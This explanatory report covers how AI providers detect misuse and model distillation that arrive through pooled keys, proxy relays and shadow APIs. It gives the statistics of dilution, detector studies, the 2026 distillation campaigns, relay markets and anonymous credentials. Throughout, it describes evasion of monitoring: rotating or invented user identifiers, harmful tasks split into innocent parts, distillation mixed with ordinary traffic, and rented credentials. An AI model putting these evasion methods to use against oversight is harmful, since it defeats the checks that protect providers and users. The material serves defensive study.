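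Short requests contain less evidence of who wrote them, although having more of them can help. The word-based system in *PromptPrint* named the right author 39 per cent of the time with five training prompts per person and 62 per cent with 20. More requests don't always solve the problem. For example, if a shop's staff use an app that sends customer reviews to a model and asks whether each one is positive, the staff member who clicks the button writes none of the text.

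When many users share a key, even software that rarely makes a mistake can produce mostly false links. The 8,000 daily conversations in the earlier example form about 32 million pairs, of which only 12,000 join two conversations by the same person. If the software finds all of those and wrongly links one in a thousand of the rest, it will make about 32,000 false links, and its precision will be 27 per cent. If it then groups everyone connected by a chain of links, it could merge most of the key's users.

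A provider could tune its software on customers that send reliable user identifiers, because it could compare the software's groups with the true users. It would still have to assume that a relay's users behave like those of an honest app.

Even if a provider has perfectly grouped one user's past conversations, it has no identifier to block, so it must decide whether each new conversation belongs to that group. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar task by assigning new listening sessions to users after only five songs. When the number of users was unknown, they scored 0.22 on KKBOX. If the intermediary is honest, the provider can avoid this problem by sending it the request numbers of the suspicious conversations and asking which account they came from.

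### Privacy and linking without names

Some people use an intermediary so that the provider can't connect their conversations. Grouping those conversations by writing style defeats that purpose, even if the provider never learns a name. Patel and colleagues warn that people may not know their ordinary prompts can identify them. Zhang and colleagues made a similar point about shared film accounts, which may give household members some privacy without their intending it.

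Leaving out a user's name also protects them less than it seems to. Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and asked an AI agent to find out who they were. It correctly identified 67 per cent of them, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. But the agent also seems to have identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI, and such interviews are closer to what people tell a chatbot.

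Grouping makes such identification easier because it collects more facts about one person. Lermen and colleagues matched people across film forums at 90 per cent precision. They matched 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A question about an illness may reveal little by itself, but it may point to one person when grouped with questions about a small town and an unusual job.

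Telling apart the people who share an account can also protect them. White and colleagues suggested that doing so on a family computer could keep one person's sensitive searches from showing up in another's results. On a pooled key, it could keep an innocent user from being blocked for something a stranger wrote.

A provider can estimate, without identifying anyone, whether forty questions about toxins came from one person or a class of students, whether a supposedly personal account has a dozen users, and whether the same pattern of misuse continued after a warning. It can't learn this way whether a researcher works at a legitimate laboratory. Trying to find out whether someone banned from one app has moved to another would require comparing people across unrelated services, which is much more intrusive.

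A provider can limit the intrusion by grouping only conversations that a classifier has already flagged, only within one key, and deleting the groups after review. Comparing fewer conversations also reduces the number of mistakes. Thirty flagged conversations form 435 pairs, so if the software wrongly links one pair in a thousand, the provider should expect fewer than one false link. The real error rate would be higher, because flagged conversations tend to be about the same subjects, and the software can no longer use subject to tell people apart. If it wrongly linked 5 per cent of the pairs and all thirty conversations came from different people, it would make about 22 false links.

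This approach works best against people whose individual requests look suspicious. Someone who divides a harmful project into innocent-looking questions may have only one flagged conversation, or none. To find that person's other conversations, the provider would have to search through those of everyone else using the key.

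## Proxy networks that mix distillation with ordinary traffic: how dilution works

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. A company that secretly distils a rival's model wants good answers to ordinary questions about code, data or mathematics, so its requests may contain nothing a misuse classifier would normally catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with complete reasoning. Any office worker might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest distillation.

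### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account on average. The companies reached Claude through relays. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and made distillation harder to detect by mixing it with requests from unrelated customers.

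Much of the evidence Anthropic describes came from outside the text of the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, and unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together.

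Anthropic attributed the largest campaign, more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Every request contained the same added prompt, which told Claude to write out its reasoning. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), that fixed prompt linked the accounts.

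Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, another Chinese company. To work out how much each company had taken, Anthropic therefore had to link accounts to each other and also separate the users within shared accounts.

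In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the distillation of US AI models that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies spread their requests over different accounts, models and platforms. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that some requests went through aggregators that strip identifying metadata, and that operators switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the attributions.

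### One abuser among 10,000 users

The effect of dilution is easiest to calculate for a single key. Suppose 10,000 users share a key and each sends 100 requests a day, a million in total. The provider's classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, so it raises about 1,000 false flags on an ordinary day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that count (the typical size of its chance variation) is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32.

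Suppose one of the users is an abuser and the classifier flags half of that person's 100 requests. The key's total rises by about 50, or 1.6 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a rise that large about one day in 18. If the provider investigates only when the total is three standard deviations above normal, it will notice this abuser on about 8 per cent of days.

Counting flags per user gives a different result, because a harmless user is expected to get 0.1 flags a day and the abuser 50. The table shows how many of the 10,000 users would reach each count by chance if all of them were harmless.

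| Flags in one day | Harmless users expected to reach this count |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 952 |
| 2 or more | 46 |
| 3 or more | 1.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.04 |
| 5 or more | 0.0007 |

If the provider reviewed everyone with at least five flags, it would review a harmless user about once in four years and would find the abuser on the first day. The improvement comes entirely from knowing which requests come from the same user, since the classifier is no more accurate than before.

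That improvement disappears if the intermediary rotates the identifier. When it does so after every two requests, the abuser's 50 flags are spread over about 50 identifiers, roughly one each, and those identifiers look much like 952 harmless users.

Without identifiers, the signal from one abuser weakens in proportion to the square root of the number of users on the key. Suppose the key has U users who each send n requests, and the classifier flags a share p of harmless requests and a share q of the abuser's. The abuser then raises the key's total of flagged requests by about q√n / √(Up) standard deviations. An abuser who stands out by 16 standard deviations on a key with 100 users would stand out by only 0.16 on a key with a million.

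Waiting helps if the false-flag rate stays constant. Over four days the abuser adds 200 flags while the standard deviation doubles to about 63, so the rise reaches 3.2 standard deviations. But if the false-flag rate goes from 0.1 to 0.105 per cent because biology students have exams, the students add 50 flags a day, as many as the abuser, and waiting won't help tell the two apart.

Per-user counts have a weakness too, because false flags tend to cluster among a few users. The 1,000 daily false flags might all come from 20 toxicologists with 50 each. The abuser would then be one of 21 people with the same count, and someone would have to read what they wrote to tell them apart.

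### Means, totals, maximums and higher criticism

A provider can combine the scores on a key in several ways. Counting total flags favours small keys. With a limit of 1,500 flags a day, a key with 20,000 harmless users would exceed the limit, while a key with 20 users, all of them abusers, would stay below it. Taking the mean corrects for size, but ordinary traffic dilutes it, and in the example it moves only from 0.100 to 0.105 per cent.

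The maximum is the highest score of any one user or request. Harmless users can't dilute it, because adding people with no flags leaves the abuser's 50 flags unchanged. A maximum over requests is less useful against distillation, since each request can look ordinary. A maximum over users also fails when there are many abusers with low scores.

Suppose ten people on the key each have three flags. They raise the key's total by about 29 flags, less than one standard deviation. The highest count for any one user is three, which harmless users alone reach on about three days in four. But the number of users with three or more flags rises from an expected 1.5 to 11.5, about eight standard deviations above normal.

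A method called higher criticism looks for this kind of excess. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey's score compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance:

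HC(α) = √N × (share of results significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here N is the number of tests, and α is the chance that a harmless case passes the cutoff. The psychologist's score is −0.43, so there is no sign of a real effect. Donoho and Jin's method calculates the score at many cutoffs and takes the largest, because nobody knows in advance how strong the abnormal cases are.

For the ten weak abusers, the best cutoff is three flags. With N = 10,000, α = 0.00015 and an observed share of 0.00115, the score is about 8. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations with similar numbers of tests, in which a slightly modified score exceeded about 4 by chance only 1 per cent of the time.

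The 2004 paper also gives a detection boundary, which separates signals that a test can find from those that no test can. The boundary is exact only as the number of tests grows without limit, but it is a rough guide for 10,000 users. When between about 10 and 100 of them are abusers, higher criticism can detect weaker abuse than the maximum can. With 40 abusers, each one's score has to be about 1.4 standard deviations above normal for higher criticism to detect them, and about 1.6 for the maximum. With fewer than 10 abusers, the maximum does just as well.

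A high score shows that some users are abnormal, but not which ones. In the example, one or two of the people with three flags are probably harmless, so the provider would have to review each case before blocking anyone. The calculation also assumes that users' results are independent, which isn't true of a class with the same homework. It works only if the provider can count flags by user.

### Learning from labelled accounts

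To train a better classifier, a provider needs examples of distillation. It may know which accounts it banned for distillation but not which of those accounts' requests were for distillation. If 50 of a proxy account's 1,000 requests were for distillation and the provider labels all 1,000 as distillation, 95 per cent of the labels are wrong. The classifier may then learn to flag whatever the proxy's other customers were doing, such as translating letters.

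Multiple-instance learning trains a model on groups of examples when only the groups have labels. It usually assumes that a bad group contains at least one bad member and a clean group contains none. The model scores every request and uses the highest score as the account's score. Training adjusts the scoring until banned accounts score high and clean ones score low. Translated letters appear in both kinds of account, so they end up with low scores, while requests that appear only in banned accounts get high ones.

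This can go wrong if the "clean" accounts include a distiller nobody has caught, because the software then learns that some distillation is harmless. It may also learn to recognise the proxy's customers if, for example, most of them write in Chinese and most of the clean accounts' users don't. Because one distillation request can look entirely ordinary, scoring sets of similar requests would probably work better than scoring single ones.

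A provider can also test a whole batch of traffic without any examples of distillation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) converts each request into an embedding and compares batches of 1,500 requests with past harmless traffic. It adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within the old traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is close to zero when both contain the same mix of subjects.

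The test raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of harmless batches. It caught every batch in which attackers had sent at least a quarter of the requests, 93.7 per cent of batches when they had sent a tenth, and 59 per cent when they had sent a twentieth. In a subset of the data where attackers had sent a twentieth of the requests, the detection rate rose from 1.2 per cent for batches of 100 requests to 74.4 per cent for batches of 1,500.

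The abuser in the earlier example sends 100 requests out of a million, or 0.01 per cent, which is 500 times smaller than the smallest share Liu and colleagues tested. Their attackers and harmless users also mostly drew on different collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles, which probably made the two groups easier to tell apart. The test also needs a reference sample of past traffic without attackers' requests. When these made up 5 per cent of the sample, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7 per cent.

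### Judging one request or a person's history

Two studies measured how much a user's history improves detection. Both concern people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, and assume the provider knows which requests come from the same person.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. Their defence scores every request, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious for each user, and has a language model judge those together. They measured how often a detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For a small model trained for the task, the figure rose from 76 per cent on single prompts to 79 per cent on histories. For a larger model, it rose from 71 to 86 per cent, apparently because the larger model was better at connecting separate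 requests.

Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent, because harmless requests push older evidence out of a record of recent activity. But as Brown and colleagues added more harmless requests to the abusers' histories, a larger share of flagged users were innocent.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compares three detectors on 336 scenarios. The first judged each session alone and found 44.6 per cent of the attacks. The second chose the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and found 72 per cent. The third, also called Magnet, found 75 per cent by keeping a checklist of the parts needed for each kind of attack and ticking off a part whenever the model supplied it in any session. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but the small gap between the last two detectors gives little reason to prefer the checklist.

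A harmless session adds no ticks to Magnet's checklist, so dilution should affect Magnet less than it affects a method that averages scores. When Isak and Dressman tested the effect of harmless sessions, all three detectors remained fairly stable, although they suggest in their introduction that such sessions weaken the 20-message detector.

On a pooled key without identifiers, the checklist would introduce false alarms by flagging attacks that nobody was attempting. Suppose phishing has five parts, and each day one user in a thousand asks for any given part for a harmless reason. If the requests are independent, the chance that a given person asks for all five in a day is one in a thousand trillion. But on a key with 10,000 users, about ten people ask for each part every day, so their combined requests complete the checklist on more than 99.9 per cent of days.

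### One actor behind many keys

An actor who uses many keys or accounts creates the reverse problem. If the abuser's 50 flags are spread over 500 accounts, each account gains an average of 0.1 flags, as many as a harmless user gets by chance. Counting flags by account then finds nothing, and the provider can detect the activity only by looking across accounts.

Khilar tested whether the text of requests is enough to detect a distillation campaign when payment details and IP addresses don't link its accounts. The study used real chats from WildChat, treated each hashed IP address as an account, and replaced 50 accounts with members of a simulated campaign. Each member sent about as many requests as an ordinary user. Tests that scored accounts one at a time, including higher criticism, caught at most 1 per cent of the campaigns. Higher criticism can combine weak signals from separate accounts,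 but only if each account carries some signal.

The group detectors worked better. They summarise the subjects of each account's requests, compare them with the previous month's traffic and look for accounts that differ from it in the same direction. If fifty accounts ask slightly more about school mathematics than usual in the same week, they may be working together, even though the change in any one account would mean little.

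Khilar fixed the design, then tested it once on 17 later weeks. Three group detectors caught simple campaigns, built from a public set of mathematics questions, in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2 per cent. When half of each account's requests were ordinary prompts, the best detector still caught the campaign in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks, depending on the setup, and the other two caught none. All three almost always missed a campaign built from real users' prompts.

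These tests favoured detection because the campaign controlled between 14 and 50 per cent of the accounts in each one. When it controlled 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. A campaign with fifty of a provider's 100,000 accounts would control 0.05 per cent. Consumer chats may also differ a lot from API traffic.

Harmless users also coordinate, which limits how well detection can work. Students share deadlines, and companies run the same script from several accounts. In the study, harmless teams testing a model on a standard set of mathematics problems set off one detector in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as distillation did.

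Khilar derives a bound from this. Suppose a harmless group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in one week out of ten. A test that flags the campaign half the time will also flag the harmless group half the time, so it raises false alarms in at least 5 per cent of weeks. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of weeks, the test can flag the campaign at most 10 per cent of the time. A relay that forwards real people's requests may come close to this case, although Khilar didn't simulate one.

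The campaigns that evaded every detector improved a small student model at most 42 per cent as much as an easily detected campaign did. That result comes from one student model and one mathematics test, and a relay with real customers wouldn't have to invent natural-looking prompts.

Text was most useful when the provider had already identified some of the accounts involved. When Khilar gave the software 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 per cent of the total, but it was also given the campaign's size, which a real provider wouldn't know. A provider might find the first 30 per cent through shared payment cards.

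### Acting against the whole network

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation so that it can act against everything it has linked to that organisation, instead of banning accounts one at a time. If a provider bans 100 accounts a day from a network of 20,000, the network loses only 0.5 per cent of its accounts each day and can easily replace them. Even banning Alibaba's entire first pool of accounts only moved the traffic to a second pool that was already prepared.

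Wider enforcement also does more collateral harm, because banning a whole network cuts off all its ordinary customers, not just those of one relay account. Many of those customers may be using Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't allow it, but that is a different offence from distillation. Some of the accounts may run on keys stolen from legitimate companies.

Khilar proposes that the provider slow down a suspected group at random times and check whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the timing is random, ordinary changes in traffic can't explain a consistent response. A test with twelve weekly periods would take about three months. In simulations, the method exposed every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged harmless teams with a legitimate backup system 82 to 98 per cent of the time. A positive result could support an investigation but would be weak grounds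 for a ban.

The joint advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Ordinary users can be harmed even when the provider is right to suspect an account, because the account may carry mixed traffic. If a tenth of its requests are for distillation, altering every answer spoils nine ordinary ones for each one the provider meant to spoil.

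Some defences don't require the provider to identify anyone. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. Anthropic can require accounts that show signs of resale to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail.

### Whether the networks exist mainly for distillation

An April 2026 White House memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, described distillation campaigns "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a much larger proxy market that serves students, professors, hobbyists and software developers who want Claude at as little as a tenth of the official price. Qian argues that the memo and Anthropic's February account both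 misread this market as something a few Chinese AI companies designed to extract American models.

Anthropic's own evidence partly supports this. In February it described the proxies as commercial services and mentioned their unrelated customers. Accounts shared by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi also suggest a supplier with several clients. But a network can exist mainly to serve ordinary customers and still carry an enormous amount of distillation. Nobody has published what share of these networks' traffic is distillation, so traffic volume can't settle the dispute.

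The share of a network's traffic that is distillation affects how much a ban harms ordinary users. Closing a network mostly stops distillation if that share is 90 per cent, but at 5 per cent it mostly cuts off people doing homework or writing software.

The two uses also overlap, because proxy operators can save their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data. When Qian wrote, developers in China were saying this happened, but Qian called systematic harvesting and resale unverified. In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had used transcripts bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax did this to collect exchanges for training.

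A customer who asks such a proxy for help with a spreadsheet is making an ordinary request, which becomes part of a distillation campaign only when the operator sells the transcript. Identifying every customer accurately wouldn't help the provider here, because the customers aren't the ones distilling. The provider would have to find out what the proxy does with the answers.

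## Unauthorised relays and the problem of missing, changing or invented identifiers

A relay controls what the provider learns about the people sending requests through it. An app developer loses nothing by reporting its users honestly, but a relay that sent accurate identifiers for 40 customers would reveal that it is reselling one account to 40 people.

### How large the market is

Team Cymru's September 2026 measurement counted relay servers. According to Markovic, the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the number later passed 80,000. Of the initial 10,867, 9,456 ran sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. They were spread across 457 networks, none of which held more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single hosting company could shut down the market.

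The count doesn't show how many operators or customers there are, because one operator can run many servers and some servers may be nearly idle. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, points out that companies commonly use gateway software to store repeated answers and cut costs. Finding it on a server therefore doesn't prove that somebody sells access through that server.

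Team Cymru looked more closely at one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the relays, or about 13 per relay. Over eight days they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded.

The researchers thought this volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't confirm distillation because they couldn't read the prompts or answers. The ratio of input to output is weak evidence either way. Coding tools resend long files and the whole conversation with every request and often get a short answer, while a distiller usually wants long answers.

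Qian studied the people in this market through informal conversations and desk research. Account merchants supply the relays, the relays sell access to developers and companies, and some of those customers resell it. Few businesses control more than one or two of these steps. If a provider shuts down a relay, the merchants and customers remain, and a new relay can connect them within hours. A relay's own customer list may also be wrong, because one "customer" may be a reseller with 50 buyers.

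Unauthorised relays often charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official prices. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists 49 relays, the cheapest with a median discount of 97.8 per cent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar.

Qian describes three ways relays can offer such prices. They get cheap access through means such as free trial credit, educational discounts or flat-rate subscriptions that they divide among several people. Some also use accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many. They can charge for a better model than they deliver, or for more usage than the customer needed. They may also sell their customers' conversations as training data.

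### What buyers of "shadow APIs" received

The second of these practices is the easiest to check from outside. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited what they call shadow APIs, which are services that resell well-known models in restricted regions under their own credentials without disclosing how they reach the model. They started with the published code behind papers from two AI conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services. They found 17 services in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

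Qian's article refers to an audit of 17 proxies, but Zhang and colleagues tested only three in depth. They chose these for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 cases. They mainly used fingerprinting, which involves sending a model selected questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83 per cent), the answers matched a different model from the one being sold. In three more, the model matched but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

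The researchers also tried the method on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly failed 3 per cent of the checks on honest services and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions. At a 3 per cent error rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false failure, so error alone is very unlikely to explain eleven failures.

Some of the mismatches look like cheating. Two services sold GPT-5, but their answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. But in four of the eleven cases, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which looks more like careless routing or a fingerprinting error.

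A correct match didn't guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services but answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's own API. The researchers suggest the services may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Price had no measurable relation to the loss of accuracy.

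The tests ran from September to December 2025. They covered only three popular services, so they can't establish a failure rate for the whole market. Services also change models without notice.

### From false models to false users

A customer has some chance of noticing that the model isn't the one advertised, because they can compare its answers with official ones. Websites now offer to run such checks. Sellers apparently misstated their models anyway.

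Falsifying identifiers is safer for a relay than swapping models, because customers never see the identifier sent to the provider and lose nothing if it is wrong, so they don't complain. It is also more valuable, since swapping a model saves some money on one request, while hiding customers may preserve the account that all the relay's income depends on. The audit by Zhang and colleagues didn't examine identifiers, so it can't show how often relays falsify them, but it does give providers good reason not to trust an anonymous seller's claims about its users.

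Model swapping also leaves gaps in the provider's records, as the life-science platform's fallback did, so even with an accurate identifier the provider would see only part of what a customer was doing.

### Tests on the identifiers themselves

A provider can still learn something from the identifiers an intermediary sends. The tests in the table are proposals, and a suspicious result on any of them could have an innocent explanation that the provider would need to rule out.

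| What the provider measures | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests without an identifier | Flagged requests lack one much more often than the rest | The app identifies only people who log in, and abusers avoid logging in |
| Number of identifiers against traffic | Nearly as many identifiers as requests | A public website gives every logged-out visitor a session identifier |
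| How long identifiers last | Hardly any come back after the first day | People need help with a visa form only once |
| Many apparent people under one identifier | Unrelated projects in five languages, day and night | A class shares a login, or a team shares an agent |
| Near-identical work under many identifiers | 300 identifiers send the same long prompt | Students have the same homework, or a button in the app writes the prompt |
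| Replacement after a block | The blocked user's work resumes under a new identifier | A colleague takes over the project, or the operator corrects a wrongful block |

Anthropic already does something like the fifth test across accounts. Qian cites its Clio system, which looks for patterns across many conversations and once exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Qian doubts that this approach would work as well against an attack deliberately split into harmless-looking parts.

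The tests become more useful when the provider compares identifiers with something the intermediary can't easily change. For example, requests often resend the conversation history, which lets the provider link them even if their identifiers differ. If the identifier changes between the third and fourth messages of a conversation, someone has rotated it. This happens innocently when a visitor logs in, but a login should cause only one change per conversation, normally from a session identifier to an account identifier. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for an identifier that changes with every message.

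The distribution of requests across identifiers can also help reveal invented ones. If a relay invents 10,000 stable identifiers and assigns a million requests to them at random, each gets about 100 requests, and roughly 95 per cent get between 80 and 120. Usage by real customers varies far more, since some customers send two requests a day and others run agents that send thousands. An app with a daily limit of 100 requests might also have many users near 100, but it would still have plenty who used it once.

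A provider can learn about an operator from what happens after it blocks identifiers. Suppose it blocks 20 identifiers on each of two keys, and the blocked work resumes under new identifiers within a day in 3 cases on the first key and 18 on the second. The second operator either lets people sign up again too easily or gives them new identifiers itself. The old conversations may help the provider tell which. Someone who signs up again on a website normally starts with an empty account, so if a blocked conversation continues word for word under a new identifier, the operator probably kept the account and changed the identifier. This inference fails for coding tools that store the conversation on the user's own computer.

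### The pooled key with a rotating abuser

In the earlier example, 10,000 users each sent 100 requests a day through one key, and the classifier flagged half of one abuser's requests and 0.1 per cent of everyone else's. A stable identifier grouped all 50 of the abuser's flags under one user.

Now suppose the abuser's 100 requests carry 100 different identifiers. About 50 of these identifiers have one flag each, and roughly 950 harmless users also have at least one. A reviewer who checks every flagged identifier has about 1,000 cases to read, of which 5 per cent belong to the abuser. Blocking them all would cut off about 950 innocent people and barely affect the abuser, whose next request will have a new identifier.

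The provider can do much better by also counting each identifier's total requests. A harmless user with one flagged request usually has 99 clean ones too, while each of the abuser's flagged identifiers has only one request. Sorting identifiers by the share of their requests that were flagged would put the abuser's 50 at the top.

Logged-out visitors weaken this method. If the app also has 20,000 visitors who each send one request under a session identifier, the classifier wrongly flags about 20 of them. The abuser then accounts for 50 of the 70 flagged single-request identifiers, or 71 per cent. With 500,000 such visitors, the classifier wrongly flags 500, and the abuser's share falls to 9 per cent. An honest website with many casual visitors can hide a rotating abuser almost as well as a dishonest relay does.

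Counting requests doesn't work at all if the relay spreads the abuser's requests across stable identifiers that also carry other people's traffic. Each flagged request then appears under the same identifier as dozens of clean ones, as it would for a harmless user.

### Test purchases

To detect that kind of fabrication, a provider can open two customer accounts with the intermediary and send ten harmless requests from each over several days, with a unique phrase in every request. It then searches the traffic reaching its own servers for those phrases.

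If testers send ten requests from each of two customer accounts, an honest intermediary should produce two identifiers with ten requests each. One identifier on all 20 requests means the intermediary merges its customers, while a different identifier on every request means it rotates identifiers. If an identifier also appears on requests the testers didn't send, the intermediary is probably mixing customers under invented identifiers. The provider also learns which of its accounts the intermediary uses, and whether some requests never arrive because another model answered them.

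These results can also have innocent explanations. A gateway that receives no user field may send one identity for a whole account, and two test accounts opened with the same company details may count as one customer. A missing request may have gone to a second provider during an outage, or the gateway may have answered it from stored results.

A few purchases can miss a problem that affects only some customers. If an intermediary falsifies identifiers for one customer in ten, 20 independent test accounts have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that is affected. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who rely on a shadow API to repeat their model checks daily or every few thousand requests, because a service that passes once may change later, and the same advice applies to test purchases. If the account has zero data retention, the provider would also have to search for its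 test phrases as requests arrive. Buying from a relay would mean paying a business that breaks the provider's terms, so the provider would probably want to keep those purchases small.

### Identifiers that the intermediary cannot invent

All these tests examine a string that the intermediary wrote. Several proposals would instead have someone else issue it.

Some companies already use signed identifiers internally. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway with a separate service for issuing identifiers. When an employee signs in to an internal AI platform with the company login, the service signs a short-lived token naming the employee and the platform. The gateway checks the signature before accepting a request. The platform can't invent an employee because it can't forge the signature. This works because the employer controls the logins, and an AI provider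 would have to trust the employer before relying on those logins.

A public version should also protect privacy. An anonymous credential can do this by proving that a trusted issuer has approved its holder without revealing who the holder is. One method uses blind signatures. The person's software chooses a random number and disguises it mathematically. The issuer checks the person and signs the disguised number. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. Anyone can check the signature with the issuer's public key, but even the issuer can't tell who received it.

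If the issuer gives each person only a fixed number of these tokens, nobody can pretend to be an unlimited number of people. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) applies this to websites. In any one period, the number of times a person can appear on a site is limited to the total number of tokens each person can get from the issuers it accepts. If the site accepts three issuers that each give ten tokens per person, the limit is 30.

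Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) considers similar methods for limiting bots and AI agents. *STAR* (2026) lists AI services that handle sensitive subjects, such as health, as one use for an anonymous limit on requests. Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* lets users spend credits without the server learning which user is spending them.

Limits on volume don't prevent all misuse, however. If no one can link two tokens, the provider can't connect the three harmless-looking parts of a harmful project or block the person who sent them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft internet standard, accepts this limitation and rules out deny lists and audits of a bot's behaviour.

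A personhood credential avoids that limitation by giving each person a different pseudonym for each service. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link a person's pseudonyms across services, even if the services and the issuer cooperate. A provider could then group one person's requests and block that person without learning their name. A blocked person couldn't get a new pseudonym from the same issuer, but each additional issuer the provider accepts would give them another chance to get one.

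The issuer has to be someone the intermediary doesn't control. The table compares the main candidates, drawing mostly on Porcelli.

| Issuer | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government, such as an EU state | One credential per resident | People elsewhere can't get one |
| Private operator, such as World, which scans irises | One human being | One company holds the enrolment process, which depends on biometrics |
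| Phone company or online service | An account that is costly to duplicate | An attacker can buy accounts at the same price as anyone else |
| Device maker | A genuine phone or computer | It confirms nothing about the person |
| Employer | A member of staff has signed in | It covers only staff, and the provider must trust the employer |

No one can yet use these designs to identify the people behind a pooled key. Cloudflare and Apple already support anonymous web tokens, but these show only that a device is genuine or that a puzzle was solved. Porcelli's design builds on the digital identity wallets that EU states must offer by the end of 2026. Today's wallets let a person create several pseudonyms for the same issuer, so the design can limit tokens per pseudonym but not yet per person.

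Most of these proposals also assume that a person connects directly to the service. With a pooled key, each customer's proof has to pass through the intermediary, which might attach it to another customer's request. Porcelli describes a similar weakness in stored web tokens, which a dishonest site can use at another site. To prevent this with a pooled key, the user's own software would have to tie each proof to a particular request and provider.

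A person can also rent out a genuine credential. Porcelli concedes that the design can't tell a rented token from one a person gave to their own software. Qian reports that black-market sellers offered iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for World's system, then called Worldcoin, at under $30 each. Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak. If a provider limited each person to 1,000 a day, an operator of that size would need credentials from about 3,000 people, which would cost less than $90,000 at that price. That wouldn't deter a large company, but it is far more than a lone abuser could easily pay.

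### Responses to a dishonest intermediary

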